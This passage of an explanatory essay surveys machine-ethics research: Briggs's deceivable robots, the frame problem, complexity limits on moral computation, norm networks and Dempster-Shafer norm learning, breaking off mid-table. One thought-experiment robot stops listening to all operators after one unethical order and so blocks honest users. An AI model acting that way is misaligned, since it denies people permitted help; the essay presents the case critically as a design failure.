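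One could add a line saying that going straight when a tower is directly ahead will destroy the tower. Briggs points out that many more lines would have to follow, because the red tower may be hidden behind a green one, or a neighbouring tower may topple into it. The programmer's task becomes much harder if the robot can also throw things, move towers or repaint them. Repainting is especially difficult to handle because M1 tells owners apart by colour. And if the programmer did write down every way of doing damage, M1 would, like R1D1, have to work through them all before each move. Briggs imagines a robotic weapon that, while an enemy attacks, computes millions of ways in which its operators might be misusing it.

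Briggs considers two less demanding protections from Ronald Arkin's designs for military robots. One lets a person override the robot's ethical module after entering credentials, which creates a record of who did it. This would end the paralysis, but it relies on the threat of later review to restrain the people Briggs is worried about. The other is a counter that Arkin calls "guilt". It rises whenever the robot learns that it has acted wrongly, and the robot behaves more cautiously as it rises. The robot does not need to diagnose what went wrong, as Briggs observes, but it becomes more cautious only after it has done something wrong.

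### What the operator believes and intends

Suppose that someone has fixed all this, and M1's successor knows what its movements will do. The operator can still lie to it. Briggs follows the robot through a series of redesigns:

- **GI-1**, for "gullible idiot", believes everything the operator says. It refuses to go straight until the operator tells it that its sensor is faulty and the tower in front of it is really green.
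- **GI-2** can test its own sensors and trusts them over what it hears. It rejects the story about the colour. The operator then says that the owner of the red tower gave it away just before the experiment, and GI-2 knocks it down.
- **GI/PS-1**, where the added letters stand for "paranoid skeptic", stops believing the operator altogether once it has received an unethical order. Nobody can trick it, but users soon complain. One of them had merely forgotten which tower was which, and could not explain the mistake because the robot had stopped listening.

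Better sensors could not have prevented the failure in GI-2, because a camera cannot detect ownership. A machine has to rely on what people tell it about such facts, so it has to judge how far to trust them. GI/PS-1 shows that suspecting everyone is no substitute for this judgment. The robot also needs to distinguish deliberate wrongs from honest mistakes, as law and philosophy have done since antiquity.

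Briggs breaks the question of whether an operator is acting in bad faith into three parts: whether the operator knows that it is wrong to knock down other people's towers, whether they realise that this command will knock one down, and whether, knowing both, they still want the robot to carry it out. He suggests that the robot could point out that it will hit the red tower if it goes straight. An honest operator would apologise and withdraw the command.

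A dishonest person would say something plausible, and Briggs admits that he has no full solution to the problem of judging people's honesty by their own statements. He notes that doctors face this problem when a patient who may be addicted asks for painkillers. His robots are thought experiments. They show that a correct moral rule is not enough, since one clear case can establish that, but they do not show how often real machines would fail in these ways.

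### From the frame problem to moral norms

For Dennett and Briggs the frame problem is about how a mind or a machine works. The philosophers Horgan and Timmons (2009), in *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?*, think that it also tells us something about morality. They start from the view, common in cognitive science, that thinking is computation over mental representations. On this view, the mind holds items that stand for facts and transforms them by rules that someone could write as a computer program. One can lay out their reasoning roughly as follows:

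1. If people thought in this way, they would need general rules for finding the relevant facts among everything they know.
2. The frame problem has resisted every attempt to supply such rules, which suggests that there are none to be had.
3. People find the relevant facts anyway, so they probably do it without such rules.
4. Moral judgment depends heavily on finding the relevant facts, so people can probably master moral norms without exceptionless general principles.
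5. There is then less reason to expect that such principles could capture all of morality.

To explain how people find the relevant facts, if not by rules, Horgan and Timmons suggest that background knowledge can shape a judgment without being represented explicitly. Suppose someone sees a stranger whisper "hold on" into a phone and hurry out of a library. The observer may well mentally represent the whisper and the hurry, but judging the stranger considerate also depends on ordinary facts about readers, voices and callers. The usual view is that the mind must retrieve these facts, if only unconsciously. Horgan and Timmons suggest instead that the knowledge can lie in how the mind moves from what it sees to what it concludes, much as a neural network's knowledge lies in the strengths of its connections.

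If that is right, people are not in R2D1's position, because they have no list to search for the relevant items. Dennett says that people know trillions of things, such as that mayonnaise does not dissolve knives, and he also thinks it preposterous that anyone stores them one sentence at a time. But he assumes that the mind must still somehow use or test the information, and he leaves open how.

The fourth step is more secure than the fifth. Horgan and Timmons are right to say only that the lessons of the frame problem "bode well" for the claim that no set of exceptionless principles captures morality. A generalist can accept the whole account of how people judge and still reply, as Ridge and McKeever do, that a principle may explain why acts are right even if nobody uses it to decide. The existence of such a principle does not depend on human psychology unless morality itself does.

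The argument also has less force against machines than it may seem to. Every step a neural network takes on an ordinary computer is arithmetic that follows a rule. The frame problem counts against a narrower kind of rule, which selects which stored statements of fact to consult. So a machine could in principle have what Horgan and Timmons ascribe to people. But it would be harder to understand, since after a crash like M1's there would be no missing line for an engineer to add.

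### How long the search would take

Even if a machine can foresee the result of anything it might do, it may still need too long to choose. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) examines this difficulty using computational complexity theory, which studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. By convention, a problem of size n is tractable if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

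His simplest negative result concerns a machine that must find the plan with the best outcome. It has n possible actions and can combine them into plans, using each action at most once. An imaginary device called an "oracle" reports the moral value of any plan in a single step. A plan's value need not be the sum of the values of its parts. For example, whispering "hold on" and leaving the library do more good together than either does alone. To be certain of finding the best plan, the machine must consult the oracle 2^n − 1 times.

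There are 2^n − 1 ways to choose at least one action out of n. The machine must check all of them to be sure of finding the best, because it can't infer the value of one combination from the values of the others. If order also matters, as when whispering and then leaving differs from leaving and then whispering, the number of plans is n + n(n − 1) + … + n!, which grows even faster.

| Possible actions | Plans if order does not matter | Plans if order matters |
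|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 × 10^18 |

At a billion plans per second, the last entry would take about 210 years.

This result depends on no unproved conjecture, but it assumes that a plan can have any value at all, whatever the values of its parts. If the values add up, n calls are enough, since the machine can check each action once and keep those with a positive value. Similarly, in the dispute over the holism of reasons, moral calculation is easy if reasons have fixed weights and intractable if they can interact without restriction. There are also intermediate cases, such as those in which only pairs of actions interact. Twenty actions would then need 210 calls to establish all the values, although working out the best combination from them could still be hard.

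Stenseke takes most of his other results from existing computer science and applies them to moral problems. They generally assume that P ≠ NP, meaning roughly that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are not quick to solve. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it. One group of results concerns Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each node is an event and each link gives the probability of one event given another. Stenseke's example traces a runaway trolley back to stressed operators, rain and a public holiday. Computing the probability of an outcome, whether exactly or approximately, is intractable for networks in general but easy for a simple chain, where each event depends only on the one before. A designer can therefore speed up the computation by leaving out links, but Stenseke warns that the simplified network may then misrepresent what causes what,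 as it would if it left out the link from wagon to bomb.

Briggs's requirement that a robot model other people's beliefs also takes a lot of computation. A machine may have to predict what the operator will do given what the operator expects the machine to do, and so on. In one standard method, the machine considers N models of the other agent at each of l levels, and must solve about N^l planning problems. With four models and four levels, that is 256 problems, each intractable in general. The computation is smaller in practice because the machine needs few levels. Stenseke cites an analysis of many experimental games in which people reasoned about one and a half levels deep on average, and simulations in which going beyond two levels gave computer agents no notable advantage. Briggs's three questions about the operator also go no deeper than two levels.

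A machine that stores a response to every input can answer at once, however many inputs there are, but someone must first do the slow work of finding out what falls under each rule. Stenseke argues that this approach works only if the machine classifies each input correctly and the stored response is right in every instance of that input. M1 met neither condition. It classified "go straight" as a harmless movement, which was true nearly everywhere in the room.

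Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, where "perfect" means guaranteed to find the best answer in every situation. People are very unlikely to meet that standard either. His results describe the worst case, and he says they matter little when there are few options. For example, a care robot with four possible actions has at most 64 plans to compare.

### Narrow domains and the question of principle

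The natural reply to the frame problem is therefore to restrict the machine to a narrow domain. Stenseke (2025), in *How to build nice robots*, argues that current technology does not let us put a generic moral machine into an arbitrary environment. He recommends building from the bottom up, starting from a particular human practice and the people, norms and possible actions in it. For a self-driving car, "do not harm others" mostly means not hitting anyone, whereas a robot in a classroom could do harm in countless ways. In a narrow domain, the designers decide most of what is relevant in advance, which leaves the machine little to search.

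That reply is sound but incomplete. A room of soda cans, with few objects and few possible movements, is already about as narrow as a domain can be, and M1 still failed there because its knowledge was in the wrong form. Instead of writing one rule for each way of toppling a tower, a designer could give M1 a geometric model of the room and have it simulate every movement command before obeying, to see whether any red can would fall. This single check would cover driving forwards, reversing and knocking a green tower into the red one. It would take more computing than looking up a rule and would be only as reliable as the model, but nobody would have to foresee each accident. It would not help with the operator's story about a gift, because what people say can depend on facts about the world outside the room.

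Briggs describes the problems facing machine ethics as the long-standing problems of artificial intelligence in general. He says that nothing in principle prevents a solution, and he hopes that demand for ethical robots will speed one up. He does not argue for the claim that a solution is possible in principle, but Dennett's work suggests an argument. People are physical systems that face the same difficulty every time they make a sandwich, and they usually cope. So some physical systems can cope, but it does not follow that a programmer could build such a system from explicit statements and rules.

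Stenseke's impossibility result does not contradict Briggs either. A machine that cannot guarantee the best answer may still be good enough, especially if it checks as it goes, like Dennett's piano movers. The robot's remark that going straight would hit the red tower is a check of this kind. It takes one sentence, and it lets a person who may know something the robot does not do part of the search for consequences.

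## Norms stored as a network with probabilistic links

A robot that compared every possible movement with every norm it held would soon be like Dennett's R1D1, still computing when it should be acting. People in a library do not seem to go through the norms for beaches and boardrooms first. Malle and colleagues (2019) argue that a machine's store of norms should copy the main properties of human norms, including this selectivity. They propose a network that links each norm to the norms that usually apply alongside it, so that a situation activates only a small group.

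### What makes an instruction a norm

Malle and colleagues count an instruction as a norm if enough members of a community follow it (prevalence) and demand that each other follow it (normative demand). The second condition separates norms from shared tastes. Many people put milk in their coffee without demanding that others do the same, but they do expect each other to queue for the coffee. Norms also differ from values such as fairness because a norm is tied to an action and a context, while a value covers many actions in many settings.

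Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2017), in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, suggest that a norm typically requires a majority of the community to follow it and to demand that others do, though the threshold may vary with the community and the type of norm. They also allow for illusory norms, where someone believes that enough people follow the norm and that enough demand it, but neither is true. A machine that learned library manners from a forty-year-old handbook could easily acquire some illusory norms. Since the definition covers only what people do and demand, a norm can satisfy it and still be bad.

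Malle and colleagues leave punishment out of their definition of a norm, because a norm that nobody has ever had to enforce is still a norm. By contrast, *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, treats an action as normative exactly when a community's conventional patterns of sanctioning support it. Smiles, frowns and gossip all count as sanctions.

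### Six properties and what each requires

Malle and colleagues derive six properties of human norms from the definition and some early experiments, and each property places a requirement on a machine.

Norms come in several types, and a planning program has to use each one differently. A prescription gives the machine a goal, with a priority that depends on how strongly people demand it. A permission confirms a goal that the machine already has. A prohibition stops the machine from pursuing a goal if some step or result is prohibited. Prohibitions take the most computation, because in principle the machine would have to check every path it considers against all of them. Malle and colleagues therefore suggest using the prescriptions for the current context to guide planning, since they are few and safe to pursue. If the machine has a goal that is not among them, it can ask a person.

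The second property is context-sensitivity, which requires the machine to recognise where it is and activate the norms that apply there. In the early data, 95% of the prescriptions that people named for everyday scenes were specific to one scene.

Third, norms have a prevalence, so the machine must estimate how many people actually comply. The designer supplies a starting value, and the machine revises it by watching people and asking them questions.

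Fourth, demand comes in degrees. In *Graded Representations of Norm Strength*, Malle reports four studies in which people agreed on how to order words of prohibition ("frowned upon", "unacceptable", "forbidden") and of prescription ("called for", "expected", "required"), closely enough to distinguish five levels on each side. The 2019 paper puts demand on a scale from 0 for prohibited, through 0.5 for permitted, to 1 for prescribed. The machine has to store this number separately from prevalence, because people sometimes still demand what they have largely stopped doing, and they may consistently follow a mild norm because it benefits them.

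The fifth property is that people settle conflicts between norms by comparing the strength of their demands. One algorithm that Malle and colleagues describe has the machine obey as many norms as it can and minimise the total penalty for its violations. The penalty rises with the strength of the norm and the length of the violation. In the example of the phone ringing in the library, suppose, with made-up numbers, that the demand to answer a caller has strength 0.6 and the demand not to talk in the reading room has strength 0.8, that the penalty is strength times minutes, and that the call would last three minutes.

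| What the person does | Which norm suffers, and for how long | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lets it ring | Answering, 3 minutes | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 |
| Takes the call at the desk | Not talking, 3 minutes | 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 |
| Whispers "hold on" and goes outside | Not talking, 3 seconds; answering, 1 minute | 0.04 + 0.6 = 0.64 |

The machine would whisper and leave, even though its store contains no norm about whispering. But this result depends on the strengths being right and on the penalty growing in proportion to time. Three seconds of shouting would carry the same penalty as three seconds of whispering unless the machine had a separate, stronger norm against shouting.

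*A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to the robot's own efficiency. It rescales demand to run from −1 to +1 and treats "be efficient" as one more norm, a mild prescription of perhaps 0.3, so that the robot can weigh saving time against being polite. The robot is penalized for violations but earns nothing for complying with prohibitions, because otherwise it could collect endless credit for not crashing into things.

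The sixth property is that norms have an organisation, and the network is a proposal about what that organisation is.

### Nodes, links and clusters

Each node in the network is an action instruction together with its strength of demand, and each link carries the probability that the two norms it connects are active in the same context. Malle and colleagues expect the widely shared or important norms to form a core, with weaker ones at the edge. They also expect the network to have small-world properties, meaning that each node has links to only a few others and the nodes form dense clusters, but a fairly short path leads from one cluster to another. A cluster would correspond to a context. "Return books to the desk" and "keep your bag off the tables" would be in the library cluster, as would "be quiet", which would also have links to the norms for cinemas and hospital wards.

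A thousand norms make 499,500 pairs, but if each norm has links to only twenty others, the machine stores 10,000 links. More importantly, once it has found the right cluster, it compares a plan with about twenty norms instead of a thousand.

"The probability that both norms are active" could mean a joint probability or a conditional one. Suppose a machine encounters 100 situations, 20 of them in libraries. "Be quiet" is active in 30 of the 100, "check out your books" in 16, and both in 15. The joint probability is 0.15. When "check out your books" is active, the probability that "be quiet" is active is 15/16, or 0.94. When "be quiet" is active, the probability that "check out your books" is active is 15/30, or 0.5. The brief description by Malle and colleagues fits any of these. The conditional probabilities, which require directed links, would be more useful for retrieving norms. The joint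 probability would fall if the machine merely visited fewer libraries.

The 2020 paper sketches a simpler store, a three-dimensional table called a norm cube. Its dimensions are contexts, actions, and the type and strength of demand. The norms for a context are one slice of the cube. Most actions have no entry in that slice, and the robot treats them as irrelevant. A hospital robot might start with a dozen contexts, such as a hallway and a patient's room, and then divide them into variants. In a patient's room it should be quiet, but it should answer when the patient asks a question and announce itself when it delivers medicine. Malle and colleagues expect the robot to accumulate such variants over time.

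McDowell would recognise this catalogue as a code that keeps needing new exceptions. Its designers call the initial set only a starting base and do not claim that the catalogue will ever be complete. Only the variants let either store record that a feature's weight changes when other features are present, which is demand (b). A link records how often two norms are active together, but not that one should count for less when the other is present. To record that smoke makes loudness a reason in favour of shouting, someone has to enter "library with smoke" as a separate context with its own strengths. The network is therefore a good answer to demand (a), that a norm applies only in some contexts, but it makes little progress on demand (b).

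### Two routes from a scene to its norms

A network of norms is useful only if the machine can find the right cluster of norms from what it perceives. One way is to identify the context and then activate that context's norms. Malle and colleagues think it more plausible that the features the machine perceives add up to an overall likelihood of being in a context than that a long list of conditions must all be true, since a library with one feature missing is still a library.

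Bayes' rule is a standard way to do the adding up. Suppose a robot has to choose between two places. From its past movements, it gives a probability of 0.2 to being in a library and 0.8 to being in an office. It sees bookshelves, which it expects in 90% of libraries and 30% of offices. It also hears whispering, which it expects in 70% of libraries and 10% of offices. If the two features are independent of each other once the place is fixed, the calculation is:

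- library: 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.126
- office: 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.024
- probability of a library: 0.126 / (0.126 + 0.024) = 0.126 / 0.150 = 0.84

Neither clue would have done this alone, since bookshelves bring the probability of a library to only 0.43 and whispering brings it to 0.64.

This result depends heavily on the independence assumption. If the offices with bookshelves are mainly archive rooms, where people whisper 30% of the time, the office figure rises to 0.072 and the probability of a library drops to 0.64. The robot would also be wrong with some confidence in a bookshop, because bookshops are not on its list of places. Even when 0.84 is correct, a robot that activates all the library norms will be in an office about one time in six.

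The second route links each feature of a scene directly to its own norms, without the machine identifying the setting. A ringing phone activates "answer it", whispering activates "keep your voice down", and shelves activate "put books back where you found them". This route should handle mixed settings better. If a library holds a children's party, the first route has to choose between "library" and "party", while on the second the balloons and the shelves both contribute. Its weakness is that single features are poor evidence of which norms apply, since a living room can have a bookshelf without anyone there being obliged to whisper.

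Malle and colleagues also describe a way to combine the two. A few conspicuous objects activate a few norms, and because norms are so specific to contexts, even a few can make one context much more likely than the others. The machine then looks for features that would confirm or refute this guess, and checks whether the people around it behave as the guess predicts. This is easier in a narrow domain, where a nursing-home robot, for example, can look for a handful of telltale signs without scanning everything in view. The method only partly solves the frame problem, because the machine will still overlook anything its guess gives it no reason to look for, such as smoke.

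In 2019, Malle and colleagues judged that sophisticated scene understanding was not possible for artificial agents. Programs could classify objects but could not recognise the relations that define a context, such as a person in a certain role doing a certain thing in a certain place. That judgment is now out of date, since models trained on both images and text routinely describe such relations in a photograph. Engineers have also begun to build language models into robots that deal with people. For example, *SONAR* (Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad, 2024) describes a control system designed to let social robots recognise, act on and learn norms during their interactions. It is still difficult to know which of the many relations a machine can now describe should change what it does.

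### What people list and what they accept

The evidence that human norms are so specific to contexts comes mainly from two kinds of experiment, both reported by Sarathy and colleagues in 2017. In the generation experiment, 100 participants each answered one of three questions about four of eight pictures. They were asked what one is allowed to do there, not allowed to do, or supposed to do. Only 5 of the 56 common permissions appeared in more than one scene. For the library, 84% of those asked about permissions typed "reading" and 68% typed "studying", but only 32% typed "being quiet". Participants also tended to give the most popular answers first.

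In the detection experiment, 360 people said yes or no to 14 actions per picture. Seven were "local" (the top answers for that scene) and seven were "imported" (top answers for other scenes). People accepted 97.2% of the local permissions and 66.1% of the imported ones, though the rate for imported actions varied widely by scene and was 43% in the library and 75% on a jogging path. Sarathy and colleagues summarise the difference with d′ (d-prime), which converts the two acceptance rates into units of standard deviation and subtracts one from the other. The result was 1.49, where 0 would mean that people could not tell the two sets apart.

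Norms look almost entirely specific to their scenes when people list them, and much less so when people judge them, partly because people list only what comes to mind. Walking is allowed in a library, for example, but few people would think to mention it. Permissions in particular are too numerous to list in a minute, because almost anything that no norm prohibits is permitted.

The scoring widens the gap further. Sarathy and colleagues matched answers strictly, counting "listening" and "listening to music" as different actions, which reduces the overlap between lists from two scenes. They also compared only the top seven answers, so an action that came third in one scene and eighth in another counted as unique to the first. The yes-or-no task may err in the opposite direction, since someone who has to answer about an odd but harmless action will probably say yes.

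A missing entry is therefore ambiguous for a machine. Neither walking nor running is among the top seven permissions for the library, but people clearly rejected running there when asked. A robot that treated both as irrelevant because its library slice had no entry for them would be wrong about running. It needs a store of the norms that hold and a quick way to retrieve the most important ones, and the generation data are a good guide only to retrieval.

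### Why prohibitions behave differently

Both experiments focus on permissions, which neither require nor forbid anything. *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations* (Malle, Austerweil and colleagues, 2021) compared permissions with prescriptions and prohibitions. Its generation study, with 119 people, used the same eight kinds of scene and told each person what role to imagine, such as a farm worker in a field. Its recognition study measured the answers and response times of 360 people. The recognition study has the same design and sample size as the 2017 detection experiment and nearly the same results for permissions, so it probably uses the same data and should not count as a second confirmation.

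| | Permissions | Prescriptions | Prohibitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ten norms unique to one scene | 82.5% | 87.5% | 48.8% |
| Local actions accepted | 98% | 95% | 83% |
| Imported actions accepted | 65% | 51% | 68% |
| Time to accept a local action | 1,095 ms | 1,087 ms | 1,522 ms |
| Time to accept an imported action | 1,318 ms | 1,330 ms | 1,374 ms |

People accepted a local prescription about a quarter of a second faster than an imported one, as one would expect if the picture had already activated the local norms before the question appeared. Local prohibitions had no such advantage and were even slower than imported ones, though Malle and colleagues suspect that this reversal is a fluke, because times were so far equal in a replication with new scenes.

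They explain the difference by what each type of norm is for. A prescription tells people what to do, so it is useful to have in mind on entering a place, while a prohibition is useful only when someone is about to break it. Some beaches allow nudity, so people on other beaches may need a norm against it, but nobody arriving at a beach needs to recall the norm against murder.

Another explanation is that prohibitions simply hold more widely. If "no littering" comes from the beach list and also applies on the jogging path, people who accept it there are correct. Malle and colleagues reject this because d′ was much lower for prohibitions (0.50) than for prescriptions (1.44), and they infer that people have difficulty telling local prohibitions from imported ones. But d′ counts every accepted import as an error, so it would also be low if the imports did apply. Better evidence for their view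 is that responses were slow and that people accepted only 83% of the local prohibitions, which other participants had supplied. To check whether the negative wording "not allowed" caused the delay, they also tested "forbidden", which was about 100 milliseconds faster but still slower than any wording for the other types of norm.

If this account is right, a network that calls up norms by context works well for prescriptions but poorly for prohibitions. The machine would instead have to check prohibitions when it considers an action, against what that action would do. Briggs's robot M1 failed at this step when it did not connect "go straight" with a falling tower. Many of the highest-stakes norms, such as those against killing and stealing, are prohibitions that hold nearly everywhere, so clusters for libraries and restaurants do little to organise them.

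### Is there a network in the mind?

Malle and colleagues proposed the network's structure as a hypothesis in 2019, and said that little was known about how people organise norms. By 2021 they still had no direct evidence for it. They had found that people tend to type the most widely shared norms first, with a modest correlation of −0.26 between how many people named a norm and how late it came in the list. This fits a network with a core, but it would fit a plain list in order of importance equally well.

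The 2021 paper also raises the open question of whether two norms come to mind together because memory links them directly or because the features that trigger each of them were both in the picture. Shelves and readers occur together, so "put books back" and "be quiet" would be active together even in a mind that contained no link between them. In that case, the links would reflect which features occur together in the world, not how the mind stores norms. A machine might use them anyway, but there would be no reason to expect them to hold in a place where the usual features do not occur together.

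The most direct test of a norm network so far concerns a different kind of link. *Beyond the single norm* (2023) surveyed 1,000 people in the north-eastern United States, asking them to estimate how many others there agreed with each of 50 statements about offshore wind power, energy and the environment. Estimates for statements with similar content tended to be correlated. In a later experiment with 2,474 people, the researchers told some participants the true level of agreement with one statement, for instance that 85% considered offshore wind a good source of energy. These participants also raised their estimates for related statements, and by more when the original correlation was stronger. The effect was small, with a model estimate of 4.04 on a seven-point scale for statements with no correlation and 4.24 for those with a correlation of 0.6.

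That is evidence that beliefs about a community's views are correlated and change together. It is not evidence that a scene activates a cluster of instructions, because most of the statements were opinions about energy policy and the links were correlations between estimates. If a library begins to allow phone calls, links between beliefs that change together might prompt a robot to check whether eating is now allowed too, whereas links that record only which norms are active together would give it no reason to check.

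Some researchers doubt that norms are stored as separate items. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) describes several alternatives. Birch suggests that people have models of how to perform skilled actions, and Colombo suggests that they have learned maps of which actions bring rewards in which surroundings. Westra and Andrews suggest that some norms exist only in repeated patterns of interaction, and that no individual mind represents them.

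Leibo and colleagues develop the most detailed rival account for a reader interested in machines, because they model a person as something like a large language model. On their theory, people act by completing patterns, in effect asking what kind of situation this is, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in such a situation. The first question resembles the first of the two routes above, but people don't pick the answer from a list of contexts. Most norms are implicit in the strengths of the network's connections. Explicit norms are pieces of text in memory, which the person retrieves when they resemble the situation. In their example, Alice sees an apple and a banana and is likely to eat the apple, but a memory that eating apples is forbidden makes her more likely to eat the banana. If she saw an apple and a plate instead, she would need no stored norm against eating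 the plate.

The experiments above do not distinguish this theory from the norm network. Someone who completes patterns would also type "reading" first on seeing a library, and would accept it quickly. Leibo and colleagues argue, mainly against theories of rational choice, that their theory is the simpler explanation of known facts about norms. They do not test it against a norm network.

An advantage of the network for engineers is that they can inspect a node and change its strength. Malle and colleagues add that a machine that has only learned how to behave cannot recognise that two norms conflict, because it has no norms to compare. This objection has less force against a system that can retrieve norms as text and reason about them, as Leibo's actors can. Leibo and colleagues also accept that explicit examples remain valuable for rare exceptions and for patterns that depend heavily on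 context. Malle and colleagues wanted explicit norms for these same cases.

### From etiquette to moral cases

The scenes in these experiments were a library, a cave, a beach, a boardroom, a restaurant, a public restroom, a jogging path and a vegetable harvest. Malle and colleagues chose public places that were easy to tell apart, because public places were the most likely to elicit shared norms. They acknowledge that eight kinds of restaurant would probably have produced less specific norms, and that dangerous settings might have brought more prohibitions to mind. The participants were American users of an online labour market, and their behaviour in these places was not observed. The experiments therefore measure what people say the norms are. The rates at which people mention or accept a norm are not its prevalence, which is defined as the share of people who comply.

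It is unclear whether results about libraries extend to morality. *Norms* (2025), a chapter in a handbook of moral psychology, argues that social and moral norms are hard to separate without adopting a particular theory, and the definition by Malle and colleagues covers both. People may well store "do not lie" in the same form as "do not shout". But the generation and detection experiments worked so well because people largely agreed about the scenes and no scene set one strong norm against another.

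Suppose a patient in her room asks the hospital robot whether her test results are bad. The robot knows that they are, but the doctor has not yet spoken to her. The robot has correctly identified the context, including the variant in which a patient asks a question. The norms to answer truthfully, to leave diagnoses to the doctor and to avoid causing distress are all active, strong and in the right cluster. The robot's choice therefore depends on their relative strengths, and nurses asked to supply those strengths might well disagree.

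## How uncertain norms are represented and learned

Suppose the robot's designer puts the patient's question to four nurses, and two of them think the robot should tell her the truth. The designer might store 0.5 for that norm. A designer who has asked nobody might also store 0.5, having no reason to lean either way. A single number can't distinguish these cases, but the two robots ought to behave differently, because the second could learn a lot by asking a nurse, while the first already knows that nurses disagree.

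Sarathy and colleagues attach two numbers to each norm. They take the idea from Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence that the statistician Arthur Dempster started in the 1960s and Glenn Shafer developed in a 1976 book.

### Belief, plausibility and the gap between them

Ordinary probability theory spreads a total weight of 1 over the possible answers to a question. Dempster-Shafer theory also lets a reasoner put some of that weight, called mass, on a group of answers without dividing it among them. For example, a visitor to a library may be unsure whether talking is forbidden. The visitor sees a sign asking for silence and gives a mass of 0.3 to "forbidden". People are chatting at the checkout desk, so the visitor gives 0.4 to "not forbidden". The remaining 0.3 goes to "one or the other", which favors neither answer.

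The theory defines two quantities from these masses:

- **Belief** in a claim is the total mass on answers that guarantee it. The belief that talking is forbidden is 0.3.
- **Plausibility** is 1 minus the belief in the opposite claim, here 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. It is the support the claim would have if all the uncommitted mass turned out to favour it.

Together they form the uncertainty interval [0.3, 0.6]. Its width, the uncommitted mass, measures ignorance, and its position reflects disagreement in the evidence. A designer who has asked nobody should store [0, 1], and one who has asked hundreds of nurses and found them evenly split should store an interval close to [0.5, 0.5]. An interval based on four nurses' answers should have a width between these two.

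In the notation of Sarathy and colleagues, the library norm reads:

[0.3, 0.6] :: in(library, X) ⇒ F action(X, talking)

The interval stands in front of the norm, and F means "forbidden". Their made-up library contains five such norms.

| Norm for someone in the library | Interval |
|---|---|
| Must be quiet | [0.9, 1] |
| May read | [0.8, 0.95] |
| Must not yell | [0.9, 1] |
| Must talk | [0, 0.3] |
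| Must not talk | [0.3, 0.6] |

In the last two rows, the intervals for "must talk" and "must not talk" are both 0.3 wide, although Sarathy and colleagues describe the first as tight and the second as wider. The robot is therefore equally ignorant about each. It is more confident in rejecting "must talk" only because all its evidence is against that norm.

### Learning an interval from answers

The learning program starts with a group of norms that share a context and a type of instruction, such as everything one may do in a library. Each source of evidence then answers yes, no or "unknown" for each norm in the group. A source can be a person or a sign at the entrance, and the designer can give some sources more weight than others. After each answer, the program moves both ends of the norm's interval:

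- new belief = p1 × old belief + p2 × belief implied by the new answer
- new plausibility = p1 × old plausibility + p2 × plausibility implied by the new answer

The weights p1 and p2 add up to 1, and p1 determines how slowly the program changes its mind.

The printed algorithm gives an undefined result when it works out what the first answer implies. It uses the fraction Bel(N ∩ d) / (Bel(N ∩ d) + Pl(d \ N)), where N is the norm, d is the new set of answers, and d \ N is the part of d in which the norm fails. Before anyone has answered, the program has no belief in any particular set of answers, so Bel(N ∩ d) is 0. If the first answer is yes, the norm holds throughout d, so Pl(d \ N) is also 0 and the result is 0/0. If the first answer is no, the plausibility calculation gives 0/0 instead. The equations in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts* suggest a solution,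 because Sarathy and colleagues calculate the fraction from the new evidence alone. If the program treats an answer as fully reliable, a yes then implies [1, 1] and a no implies [0, 0].

With that convention, p1 = 0.8 and p2 = 0.2, one norm develops like this:

| Answer | New belief | New plausibility | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | [0, 1] |
| Yes | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1 | [0.2, 1] |
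| Yes | 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.36 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1 | [0.36, 1] |
| No | 0.8 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.288 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 | [0.288, 0.8] |

The interval's width goes from 1 to 0.8, 0.64 and 0.512. Each answer multiplies it by p1, whatever the answer is, so the width depends only on the number of answers, as a measure of ignorance should. However, Sarathy and colleagues also write that the remaining uncertainty reflects imperfect agreement among the people who answered, and their own results count against this. Everyone agreed that one may read in the library and 42% agreed that one may talk there, but the learned intervals, [0.63, 1.0] and [0.27, 0.64], were both 0.37 wide.

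The order of the answers matters too. If the same three answers had come in the order no, yes, yes, the final interval would have been [0.36, 0.872]. With p1 = 0.8, the latest three answers carry almost half the weight, even after a thousand others. This weighting helps if the library has just begun to allow phone calls, but hurts if the order is accidental.

*Dempster-Shafer Theoretic Learning of Indirect Speech Act Comprehension Norms* (Wen, Siddiqui and Williams, 2020) reuses a norm-learning algorithm for politeness. The goal was for a robot to learn what people mean by phrases such as "Can you get some noodles?", depending on whether the listener is a waiter and whether the scene is a restaurant. In the study, 37 people picked the likely meanings. When the listener was a waiter, 27% chose "the speaker is asking permission" and 27% chose "the speaker wants the listener to cook", but the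 learned intervals were [0.194, 0.461] and [0.024, 0.291] respectively. Since the algorithm is deterministic and the shares were equal, the order of the answers must explain the difference. For a fixed set of answers, it would be better to count them or to average the algorithm's results over many random orders.

### What the test runs showed

Sarathy and colleagues tried the algorithm on 30 people's yes-or-no judgments from the detection experiment with photographs. They chose six actions for each of two scenes, a library and a jogging path, and four of the actions (running, sitting, walking and washing hands) were the same in both. Running was clearly unacceptable in the library and clearly acceptable on the path, so a program that learned about running in general would have failed. The intervals began wide, narrowed with each person, and settled around the share of people who had said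 yes in that scene. When they ran the data through repeatedly in random order, the end points were much the same.

The result is modest, because the program processed every answer and came close to the average of those answers, as a running average would. Nobody tested its intervals against answers from people it had not learned from, or compared it with a simple count. It kept the two scenes apart because the researchers had already sorted the answers by scene.

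In the second paper, two simulated agents walk from a library into a boardroom and learn norms from what they observe. Agent 1 always knows which place it is in, but Agent 2 is unsure near the threshold, so it counts what it observes there toward the norms of both places, with different weights.

| Permission | People who said yes | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
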